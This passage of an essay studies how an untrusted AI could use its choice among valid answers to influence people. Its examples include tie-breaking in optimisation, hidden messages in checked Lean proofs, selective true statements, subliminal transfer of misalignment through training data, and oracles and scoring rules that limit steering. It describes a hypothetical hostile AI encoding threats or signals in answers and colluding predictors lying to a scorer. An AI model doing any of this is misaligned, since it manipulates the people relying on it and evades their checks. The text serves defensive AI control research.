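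### Rules that break ties

The simplest way to reduce the number of ties is to add a secondary objective. The organiser could ask for the selection with the largest audience and, if several tie, the one with the least travel. This favours speakers who live nearby. If two of the four established speakers live equally far away, and further than the others, a tie remains over which of them to leave out.

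Lexicographic objectives extend this to a ranked list, in which each objective only decides between solutions that tie on all the earlier ones. After audience and travel, the list could continue with "include speaker 1 if possible", then "include speaker 2 if possible", and so on through every speaker, until only one selection can remain. This can take up to one further optimisation per yes/no decision, and Eldridge and colleagues' model has 24,264 such decisions about whether a plant is on in a given hour.

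Each step also has to be exact. Suppose the organiser accepts any total within 1% of the best in the first step, then applies the other objectives to all selections that do at least as well as the reported total. Four selections remain if the answerer reports 540, and 28 remain if it reports 535. The answerer can report whichever total leads to the final selection it prefers.

A small perturbation can break all the ties in a single optimisation. We can number the famous speakers 1 and 2, the established speakers 3 to 6, and the newcomers 7 to 10, and add 1/2 to speaker 1's audience, 1/4 to speaker 2's, 1/8 to speaker 3's, and so on, halving each time. The additions sum to less than one listener, and different totals were at least five listeners apart, so no worse selection can overtake a better one. No two selections have the same sum of additions, so exactly one is now best. It leaves out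 speaker 6, who has the smallest addition of the four established speakers.

This works only if the tolerance is smaller than the differences that the perturbation creates. Sioshansi and Tignor give the default tolerance of CPLEX, a widely used solver, as 0.01%, which is 0.054 for a total of about 541 listeners. Leaving out speaker 5 instead of speaker 6 lowers the perturbed total by 0.016, and leaving out speaker 4 lowers it by 0.047, so three of the four originally tied selections remain within the tolerance. To leave only one, the tolerance would have to be below about 0.0029%. With thousands of yes/no decisions, the smallest additions would be far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent alongside the totals.

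When quantities can vary continuously, ties can be broken by adding a strictly convex penalty, which is lower at the midpoint between any two different solutions than it is on average at the two solutions themselves. Suppose two plants can each produce up to 100 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour, and the operator needs 100 megawatts for an hour. Every split costs $2,000. If the operator adds $0.001 times the square of each plant's output to the cost, an equal split becomes the only optimum. The same reasoning applies whenever the midpoint between two valid solutions is also valid. If two solutions tied for best, their midpoint would be better than both, so there can be only one best solution.

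But the penalty barely distinguishes between splits near the optimum. The equal split now costs $2,005, and a tolerance of 0.1% allows about $2 more. Any split that gives the first plant between about 18 and 82 megawatts meets that limit, so the answerer can still give one plant more than four times as much as the other. The method also does not work for yes/no choices, such as whether to accept a talk, because they have no midpoint.

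Every tie-breaking rule favours someone. In the perturbed problem, speaker 6 loses because of their assigned number, and would lose again at every conference with the same speakers and numbering. Drawing new numbers by lot each time would spread the losses among the speakers. If the answerer assigns the numbers, it keeps the choice that the rule was supposed to remove, so someone else has to set the numbers before the answerer sees the problem.

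### Tighter tolerances and separate prices

A tighter tolerance limits the answerer's freedom under any of these rules, but it is much easier to achieve in some systems than in others. ERCOT made its tolerance a thousand times smaller after confirming that this would not slow its market down. *Smart Home Energy Management System for Power System Resiliency* (2020) describes a system for a single home whose solver stalled at a tolerance of 0.01%. With a tolerance of 1% and a five-minute limit, the solver still stalled 7.5% of the time, and the system then used the best solution found by then. Even a tolerance of zero would not remove exact ties, such as the one between the two best schedules in the PJM study.

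Eldridge and colleagues tested a pricing rule that leaves the choice of schedule open but removes its effect on prices. The usual rule calculates prices from the plants in the chosen schedule. The alternative calculates them without using the schedule, from a simplified problem in which a plant can be partly on. Under the alternative, consumers paid $53.66 million for energy in all 100 schedules. Plants' profits still varied because different plants ran, but typically by amounts similar to the small differences in total cost. The alternative roughly halved average make-whole payments by avoiding a few very large ones. It reduced these payments in only 19 of the 100 schedules.

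This approach works only when the harmful effect can be separated from the choice. For example, an operator can calculate a price without knowing which plants will run. The approach would not work for assigning speaker slots, because a speaker needs a slot to have an audience.

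## How can a verified answer influence those who read it or learn from it?

A timetable affects people when they follow it, but a longer answer, such as a mathematical proof, can also affect them while they read it. Paul Christiano warned of this in 2010 in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which describes a hostile AI that can reach people only through a filter. He pointed out that if the filter lets through any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the proof might also encode a threat that tricks its reader into giving the AI more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

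On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and came without a paper that people could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed both versions and reports that they prove the same five theorems (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

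### What the Lean check ignores

Besides running the Lean check, people must make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted, but this takes little reading. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the longer proof, two of the proof's 175,187 files contain the whole claim, and the others only lead up to it. Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already had an expert-vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

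The author decides almost everything else. The checker ignores comments and accepts a lemma (an intermediate theorem) under any name, whether or not the final argument needs it. If ten lemmas don't depend on each other, it accepts them in any of about 3.6 million orders. It also accepts any valid proof of the theorem.

The two Riemann proofs show how much valid proofs of the same theorem can differ. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers tried to shrink the original by deleting code that the final theorems don't use. They could remove only about 8%, and the result never compiled. Yet the rewritten version has less than half a percent as many lines as the original. Most of the original was therefore specific to Alpöge and Claude's argument and not necessary for the theorem. The rewrite also has a second, more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, with explanations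 for human readers, and checking doesn't favor either edition.

Few people will read all of even the short version, so most will depend on explanations outside the code. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page draft guide, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini, AI systems from three different companies. Lean checks none of this text. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the meaning until Lean accepts the result. They found that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't match the written one. A Lean proof can therefore be valid while the text people read contains mistakes, or claims its author included for another purpose.

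Lean code can also affect the computer that runs it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes isolating Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from the rest of his computer before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file. For the Riemann hypothesis, several checkers ran on an inert export, which contains the proof without any malicious code from the source files. The export protects computers but not anyone who reads the original. The checks give no reason to suspect that any of these proofs carries a message, but they would have accepted a proof that did.

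### Using a proof without reading it

People can avoid a message in a proof by not reading the proof. Lean makes this easier through proof irrelevance, which treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. Nothing that mathematicians build in Lean on the Riemann hypothesis can therefore depend on which proof of it they use. Often they need only the statement. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and any valid proof of the hypothesis removes that condition.

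Proof irrelevance is less useful to the conference organiser, who needs an actual timetable. Suppose a Lean proof establishes that a valid timetable exists for several hundred talks. The axiom of choice, one of Lean's standard axioms, then lets mathematicians refer to a particular valid timetable. The proof's author has no influence over which one, because it is the same whichever timetable the author had in mind. But the axiom gives no way to compute that timetable, so the organiser can't print it.

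Christiano's remedy was a filter that runs the checker and tells the user only whether the AI succeeded. It always reports at a fixed time, so the AI controls at most one bit. If the AI succeeds, the user knows the theorem is true, but the user learns much less from a failure because the AI may have withheld a proof. Christiano also proposed assembling complete answers from many one-bit replies.

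Anyone else who hears the filter's report has to trust whoever ran it, unless the report comes with a zero-knowledge proof. *zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) presents the first zero-knowledge proof system for Lean. The system turns a Lean proof into a short certificate that anyone can check and that reveals little beyond the fact that a proof exists. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib.

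The certificate was designed to protect the prover's secrets, such as the source code that a proof of a program's safety would give away. It could also protect readers from the prover, but a trusted program would have to receive the proof and produce the certificate. Making a certificate involves random numbers, and an untrusted AI that picked them could choose among many valid certificates, much as it could choose among fingerprints in the short arguments described earlier.

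All these methods also leave readers without the ideas in the proof, which are much of what mathematicians want from it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, remarks that the checks establish the theorem without explaining its proof, and reports that Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority, and wants to study a proof before claiming to know that its theorem is true.

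Readers have already started studying the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. These readers are studying what the checker did not determine, including the author's choice of route and ideas. Withholding it would protect them from the influence of those choices, but would also prevent them from studying the proof.

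Someone else could rewrite the proof before anyone reads it, choosing new names, comments and an order for the lemmas. This would take those choices away from the original author, but the author's choice of ideas would remain, and the rewriter would gain some discretion too. Sernau's version wouldn't provide much protection of this kind if people distrusted Claude, because Claude helped write both versions.

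### Persuasion by true statements

An answerer can influence its readers without a hidden message, by openly choosing which true things to tell them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) illustrate this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdicts. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence the judge acquits everyone. With perfect evidence, the judge would convict the 30 guilty defendants.

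The prosecutor does better with an imperfect investigation. Suppose it reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works and concludes that a defendant with a "guilty" report has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though the prosecutor never lies and the judge reasons correctly.

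No investigation could lead the judge to convict more than 60% of defendants, because on average at least half of those convicted must be guilty, and only 30% of all defendants are. By the same reasoning, a judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third of defendants. Stricter readers, like stricter judges, are therefore harder to persuade in this way, although a stricter judge also acquits more guilty people when the evidence is imperfect.

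The prosecutor has to choose an investigation in advance and report whatever it finds, but an answerer that already knows the facts can choose which ones to mention. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that readers can sometimes undo this selection by being sceptical. Suppose a product has a rating from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The seller can show the rating or stay silent, but can't fake it, and buyers pay according to the rating they expect.

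If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show their ratings. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to have a 2 on average, and those with a 3 would show theirs too. Buyers would now expect 1.5 from silent sellers, so sellers with a 2 would also show their ratings. In the end, buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has a 1.

This reasoning fails if some sellers have nothing to show. Suppose half of them have never received a rating, and buyers can't tell which. Silence no longer proves a rating of 1, so buyers expect a silent seller's product to be worth about 2.57. Sellers with a 1 or 2 can therefore profit by staying silent. Buyers can also be less sceptical than they should be. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were too trusting about what they hadn't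 seen unless they got repeated feedback.

Scepticism is even harder with an untrusted AI. Buyers know that a seller wants a high price, but the conference organiser doesn't know whether the AI's goal is to help or harm C's speaker, and so can't tell which way to correct for its influence. Buyers also know that ratings run from 1 to 5, whereas someone who needs an AI to find even one answer to a hard question usually has little idea what other answers it could have given.

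*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on misleading people with true statements. More than half of the 184 executives surveyed admitted doing this in negotiations. In one scenario, the seller of a car that sometimes fails to start is asked about problems and truthfully replies that it started last week in freezing weather. Negotiators who misled others this way tended to get better terms than those who were open, but they risked a breakdown in the talks and damage to their reputation. They also considered themselves more honest than the people they had misled considered them. Their reputation suffers only if the other side finds out, which is easier with a used car than with a choice among proofs.

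True information can also mislead without anyone intending it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of which came with Lean code. Buzzard notes that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who knows only that a paper comes with checked code could easily assume that its main theorem was checked.

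### Models that learn from verified answers

Developers also train AI models on the outputs of other models, and verified answers are attractive training data because they contain fewer errors. Cloud and colleagues (2025; latest version in *Nature*, 2026) found in *Subliminal Learning* that such training can pass on traits unrelated to the content of the data.

Researchers began with two copies of the same language model. In a prompt, they told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They removed any reply that wasn't just numbers in the required format, and trained the other copy, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the prompt about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards.

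The researchers also used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned through earlier training on insecure code and sometimes recommended violence or crime. Students trained on its number sequences gave misaligned replies to almost 10% of test questions, compared with under 1% for students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. In another experiment, a misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems step by step. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment, but students trained on them still became misaligned.

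Later work extends this to other kinds of training. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026) found that misalignment could pass to a student that trained on its own replies while the teacher only scored the words in them. Kim and Choi (*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) report that a trait can pass through the scores of an AI judge whose text the student never sees. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also pick up a tendency to cheat at tasks, although this depends on the exact set-up.

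Cloud and colleagues generally saw transfer only when teacher and student started from the same base model. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting parameters towards the teacher, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that the shared starting point matters because a preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and the student can learn the preference from those numbers only if its internal structure connects the two in the same way as the teacher's does.

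Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point makes a large difference but isn't necessary. They trained students on number sequences from teachers with a favourite animal, and compared them with controls trained on ordinary models' numbers. The table gives the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and how much those students' preference typically exceeded that of their matched controls.

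| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Median difference among these, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the 19% in the last row is far more than chance would produce, but the typical effect is tiny. Most of the detailed experiments used models with only 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language. Using a student from another model family therefore seems to reduce the risk considerably but not eliminate it.

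Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. In one test, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instructions the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all of a small model's parameters, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

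Tang and colleagues also tested which features of the numbers carry the trait. They replaced every number in the training data with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher had started a reply with each number. These random sequences still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. To that extent, the trait lies in statistics of the whole dataset and not in any one reply. A filter that checks each reply separately can therefore miss it, just as a checker that checks one timetable at a time can miss a pattern across a year of conferences.

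Nobody told the teacher models in Cloud and colleagues' experiments to pass on their traits. An answerer therefore doesn't need a plan to influence a model that learns from it, and looking for signs of a plan wouldn't prevent this influence. If every question had exactly one valid reply, all teachers that answered the same questions would produce identical training data, whatever their traits. School mathematics problems come close, because each has one correct final answer, but there are many ways to write out the steps. Developers could train students on the final answers alone, but the students would then lose the worked steps that show how to reach them.

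## Which useful questions have only one correct answer?

The four selections of talks that tied for the largest audience all draw 540 listeners, so an answerer that reports only that total has no discretion. The same is true of the lowest cost, since plans that tie for cheapest all cost the same. The value alone can be useful. For example, an organiser who has already found a selection that draws 520 listeners learns that further searching can add at most 20, and may decide to stop.

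Other questions have one correct answer because they ask for a fact or a unique object. For example, a determinant is a single number calculated from a square table of numbers. If the table holds the coefficients of a system of linear equations and the determinant isn't zero, the system is nonsingular, meaning it has exactly one solution.

| What the question asks for | A use | How to check an answer |
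|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost or highest value | Deciding whether to keep looking for a better plan | One plan shows that the value is achievable, but showing that nothing beats it is often hard |
| A yes/no fact | Learning whether a chip design can reach a faulty state | A witness can confirm "yes", but "no" often has no short proof |
| A count | Estimating how often a network fails, from the number of combinations of broken links that cut it | Usually harder than checking a single solution |
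| A determinant | Finding out whether a set of equations has exactly one solution | Calculate it directly |
| A prime factorisation | Testing whether an encryption key is weak | Multiply the factors and test that each is prime |
| The solution of a nonsingular linear system | Finding the voltages in a circuit | Put the solution into the equations |
| The optimum of a strictly convex problem | Dividing output between power plants | Test that no small change improves it |

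The last column matters because having only one correct answer helps only if the checker rejects every other answer. For example, "no valid timetable exists" is either true or false, but an answerer can claim it falsely if nobody can check.

People also have to specify how the answer is written. One half can be written as 1/2, 2/4 or 0.50. The factors of 91 can be written as 7 × 13 or 13 × 7, and a product of ten different primes can be written in about 3.6 million orders, so the choice of order can carry 21.8 bits of information. Asking for factors in ascending order, or for a number rounded to six decimal places, removes this freedom.

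### Questions with at most one witness

A yes/no question is in the class UP if some fast checker accepts exactly one witness when the answer is yes and none when it is no. UP contains P and is contained in NP, according to the encyclopedia article *UP (complexity)*.

Whether a witness is unique depends on what the checker requires. For example, someone might ask whether 30 is composite, meaning a product of smaller whole numbers. If the checker accepts any divisor except 1 and 30, the answerer can give 2, 3, 5, 6, 10 or 15, which leaves it 2.6 bits of choice. The only valid answer is "2, 3, 5" if the checker requires all the prime factors in ascending order.

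The list of a number's prime factors also answers questions about their size. Dawar (2013), in *Complexity Theory*, turns factoring into a yes/no question by asking whether a number has a factor greater than 1 and smaller than k. For the number 91, the list "7, 13" proves that the answer is yes if k is 10 and no if k is 5. Either answer therefore has a unique witness, so this form of factoring is in both UP and its counterpart coUP.

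The checker must also be able to confirm that 7 and 13 are prime. Short certificates for primes have existed since the 1970s, but with the original kind, the same prime could have several valid certificates. Each certificate included a number with a particular property, which four numbers have for 13 (2, 6, 7 and 11). For a prime with 1,000 binary digits, the choice of this number can carry more than 990 bits of information.

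In *Self-witnessing polynomial-time complexity and prime factorization*, Fellows and Koblitz (1992) showed how to remove the choice. Given the complete factorisation of p − 1, a checker can quickly produce its own certificate that p is prime or composite. So the answerer only has to send the factors of p − 1, then the factors of q − 1 for each prime q among them, and so on. For 23, it would send 22 = 2 × 11, 10 = 2 × 5 and 4 = 2 × 2. Since every number has only one prime factorisation, only one such list exists.

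No AI is needed to determine whether a number is prime. EPFL describes a test, published by Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena in August 2002, that does this in polynomial time and relies on no unproved conjecture. No polynomial-time method for factoring on ordinary computers is publicly known, so an AI that could factor large numbers would be useful, and it would have no choice among valid answers.

Parity games are a less obvious case. Two players move a pebble forever along the arrows of a network of numbered points. One player wins if the largest number the pebble visits infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd. Engineers use these games to design controllers, with the controller as one player and its surroundings as the other. *The Fixpoint-Iteration Algorithm for Parity Games* (2014) points out that engineers need the winning strategy as well as the winner, because the strategy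 is the controller.

*Deciding the Winner in Parity Games is in UP ∩ co-UP* (Jurdziński, 1998) shows that a unique witness exists even though a player may have many winning strategies. The proof converts the game into one with a payment at every move, where later payments count for less. Each position then has exactly one value under best play, and the checker can confirm the list of values by comparing each position with those one move away. The checker can also derive a strategy from the list by choosing, at each position, the first move in a fixed order that achieves the position's value. This gives the engineers a working controller without letting the answerer influence which one they get.

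It is unclear whether anyone still needs help with parity games. *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* (Calude, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gave an algorithm whose running time is the size of the game raised to a power that grows only logarithmically. *Attractors Is All You Need* (November 2025) announced a polynomial-time algorithm, which would end a search of several decades. However, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (May 2026) still used parity games to gauge how hard another problem is, so the field doesn't seem to have accepted the result yet.

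### One answer, many proofs

Whether three talks fit into four slots has only one correct answer, but any of 24 valid timetables proves it. An AI system that must prove its answer can choose which timetable people see. People can prevent this by hiding the proof from readers, as with Christiano's filter, or by requiring a kind of proof that leaves the system no choice.

*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) distinguishes between proving that an answer is the unique one and having only one way to prove it. Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum studied protocols with the second property in 2016, calling them unambiguous interactive proofs. Such a protocol prescribes every message the prover sends. If the prover deviates at any point, the checker rejects with high probability, even if the original claim is true.

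The sum-check protocol, a standard way of proving counts, already has this property. Suppose an organiser can offer workshops A, B and C, but must run at least one of A and B, and can't run B and C together. The answerer claims that four combinations are allowed. Let a, b and c each be 1 if that workshop runs and 0 if it doesn't. The expression (a + b − ab)(1 − bc) is then 1 for every allowed combination and 0 for the others, so adding up its values over all eight combinations gives the count.

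To avoid adding up all eight, the checker works with remainders after division by a prime, here 101, and lets a, b and c take values other than 0 and 1.

1. The answerer adds up the expression over all choices of b and c, leaves a open, and sends the result, 2a + 1. The checker tries a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1 + 3 = 4, as claimed. It then picks a random value for a, say 5, for which 2a + 1 is 11.
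2. With a = 5, the answerer adds up over c and sends 4b² − 13b + 10. For b = 0 and b = 1 this gives 10 + 1 = 11, as required. The checker picks b = 3, which gives 7.
3. With a = 5 and b = 3, the answerer sends 21c − 7. For c = 0 and c = 1 this gives −7 + 14 = 7. The checker picks c = 2, which gives 35.
4. The checker puts 5, 3 and 2 into the original expression, also gets 35, and accepts.

Suppose the answerer sends 4a in the first step, perhaps as a signal to someone. This also passes the first test, because 0 + 4 = 4. If that were the only test, the answerer would have 6.7 bits of discretion, because 101 different straight lines pass it. But 4a equals the correct answer, 2a + 1, at only one of the 101 values the checker might pick. At any other value, the answerer has committed to a false result (20 instead of 11 when a is 5) and will be caught unless it gets similarly lucky in a later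 step. Its total chance of escaping detection is at most 4 in 101, or less than one in 10^17 with a prime near 2^61. The same odds apply to an answerer that claims a false count.

The protocol requires little computation from the checker but can require a great deal from the answerer. With 300 workshops, the checker would go through 300 such steps, while the answerer would have to add up 2^300 combinations unless it found a shortcut. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum's proofs keep the answerer's work polynomial for statements that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time with limited memory, and the number of messages doesn't grow with the size of the question. These proofs suit people who could do a long computation themselves but would rather hand it over.

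### Is a probability a unique answer?

Many questions people want to ask a powerful AI are about the world and have answers that can't be proved. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose answering them with Scientist AI, a system that would weigh theories about the world and report probabilities but have no goals. They call it critical that each question have only one valid probability. If several were equally correct, a hidden agent inside the system could choose among them to influence events.

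The argument uses the definition of conditional probability. The probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B. A prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data) and a dataset together fix both numbers, and therefore the ratio. But if B has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0, and any answer would satisfy the training objective. Operators must therefore avoid questions that contradict the information the system already has.

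The probability of an event, given some evidence, depends on the prior and the data. Suppose an organiser wants the probability that the next talk will overrun, and considers two theories, that talks overrun 20% of the time or that they overrun 60% of the time. If the theories start out equally likely and two of the last three talks overran, the answer is 53%. If the first theory starts out at 90% instead, the answer is 33%. If the theories start out equally likely but the organiser has records of only two talks, one of which overran, the answer is 44%. Each combination of prior and records gives only one answer, but whoever sets the prior or selects the records can choose among these answers.

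Later work from LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, makes these conditions explicit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assumes a neutral prior and a fixed dataset that nobody has selected to steer the result. It does not analyse deliberate manipulation of the data. It also requires a training objective with a single minimum, which the system reaches only if it gives the correct probability for every question.

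Real systems won't reach that minimum, because exact calculation would require summing over too many possible explanations. If a system's answers can be off by up to one percentage point in either direction, and it reports three decimal places, it can choose among 21 answers to each question, which gives it 4.4 bits of discretion. People can check a prime factorization by multiplying the factors, but they have no comparable test for whether 0.527 should have been 0.531. The difference rarely matters unless a decision depends on whether a risk is above or below some threshold.

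The way the system breaks a question down can give it more freedom over the answer. Scientist AI can estimate a probability directly, or average over possible explanations that another component proposes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that the two methods agree only if the system's probabilities are consistent with each other. Otherwise, the choice of explanations affects the answer.

Since uniqueness holds only at the minimum, Bengio and colleagues need a second argument for systems that don't reach it. They expect dangerous predictors to be very rare among those with similar training error, because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a system that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies per user. If the mistakes were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of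 making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

They present this as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small almost entirely because the illustration does assume it. A single bias, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could cause most of the mistakes at once. The theorem limits the probability of a dangerous predictor to the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, and the factor by which training can raise that share. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice.

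### Predictions that make themselves true

Even a perfectly calculated prediction may not be the only correct one if people's reactions to it change the outcome. Suppose the organiser publishes the forecaster's probability that the conference will be cancelled. If the published figure is 50% or more, sponsors withdraw and the true probability becomes 90%. If it is lower, they stay and the true probability is 5%. Both "5%" and "90%" would therefore be correct once published. The forecaster has only one bit of discretion, but choosing "90%" would make the conference likely to be cancelled.

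Sometimes no published prediction can be correct. For example, an organiser might hire stewards only if the forecast probability of overcrowding is 50% or more. If the stewards reduce the actual probability from 80% to 10%, any forecast of 50% or more will be too high, and any lower forecast will be too low.

A series of correct forecasts can greatly affect what happens. Bengio and colleagues consider a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is correct, so a forecaster that uses whole percentages has 51 choices, or 5.7 bits, at each step. If it always publishes 75%, the marker will take about 200 steps on average to get 100 places to the right. If it always publishes 50%, the probability of getting there within 200 steps is less than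 one in a trillion. An auditor would find the forecaster perfectly calibrated in both cases.

The proposed remedy separates prediction from publication. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and each estimate has only one correct answer, even when several announcements would come true if published. A separate program then chooses what to publish by explicit rules that people have audited, such as preferring the announcement with the lowest predicted harm. If no announcement would come true, the program can publish the one that comes closest. This moves the choice from the predictor to the people who write the rules.

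In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and a colleague propose a counterfactual oracle, which removes the AI's choice among valid answers. With a small probability, nobody reads the oracle's answer, and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. In all other cases, the oracle receives no reward, and its operators shut it down before they read the answer. An oracle that wants only reward will answer as if nobody were going to read it. An unread answer can't affect events, so there is only one best answer. For example, if the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the expected value of the quantity being predicted.

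One test of this used a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for the case where nobody read its predictions, but its error never went away for the case where people did. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earns 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true.

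This is a drawback for investors but an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent what they predict. An organiser deciding whether to hire stewards, for example, needs to know that overcrowding has a probability of 80% if nobody reads the prediction. The paper also describes a version in which the unread answers occur only in the oracle's planning model, so people don't have to throw away real answers.

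The original design has strict conditions. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when nobody reads the answer, or the oracle has no reason to be accurate. People also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after losing the first one's answer, because the first oracle might foresee this and predict a world in which they read the second answer. An AI that cares about anything besides its reward can still word its answer to influence people in case they read it.

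*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) studies predictions that guide a decision. Suppose a conference organiser wants to sell out, which has a probability of 50% at venue 1 and 25% at venue 2. A predictor forecasts the chance at each venue, and the organiser picks the venue with the higher forecast. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor is honest, the organiser picks venue 1 and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it falsely gives venue 1 a probability of 20% but is honest about venue 2, the organiser picks venue 2, where the outcome is easier to predict, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

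Hudson's solution uses two predictors and rewards each with its own score minus the other's. Steering the organiser to an easier venue now gains them nothing, because it raises both scores equally. The organiser believes the more favourable forecast for each venue. If only one predictor lies about venue 1, the organiser still goes there and the liar's expected reward is −0.22. If both lie, either one can gain 0.22 by telling the truth. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the organiser picks the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. No other symmetric scoring rule achieves this.

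The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information and that the options are described in enough detail. If "venue 1" leaves the seating plan open, for example, a forecast can still influence that plan. In a test with eight actions and eight outcomes, neural networks trained without competition learned to steer the choice, and the user's results soon stopped improving. With competition, the results kept improving. But these networks had no goal except their score. Two copies of an AI with a shared aim could both lie about venue 1 and give up only the 0.22 that either could have gained by telling the truth.

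### Who chooses the questions?

An organiser can build a whole timetable from yes/no questions. The organiser asks whether there is a valid timetable with C in slot 4, then whether there is one that also has A in slot 1, and then whether there is one that also has B in slot 2. The correct answer is yes each time, and the organiser ends up with "A1 B2 C4". The answerer had no choice, because each question had only one correct answer. C is at the end of the afternoon because the organiser placed it there in the first question.

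Whoever writes the questions can reach any of the 24 timetables in this way, so they have all 4.58 bits of discretion. If the organiser asks an AI what to ask next, the AI regains that discretion, even if a flawless checker confirms every answer. An AI that only answers questions can also influence the sequence by refusing one, if the organiser then asks a different question. To prevent this, the organiser has to fix the questions, their order and the response to a refusal before the AI sees the problem.

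## Can the answerer be made to give the first valid answer in a fixed order?

An organiser who builds a timetable from yes/no questions decides the result by choosing what to ask. The organiser can instead choose the questions by a fixed rule. If each question is about the earliest option still open in dictionary order, correct answers lead to the first valid timetable in that order, whatever the answerer wants. Christiano proposed this in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* as a way to use an AI that is hostile to its users and far cleverer than they are.

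### One bit at a time

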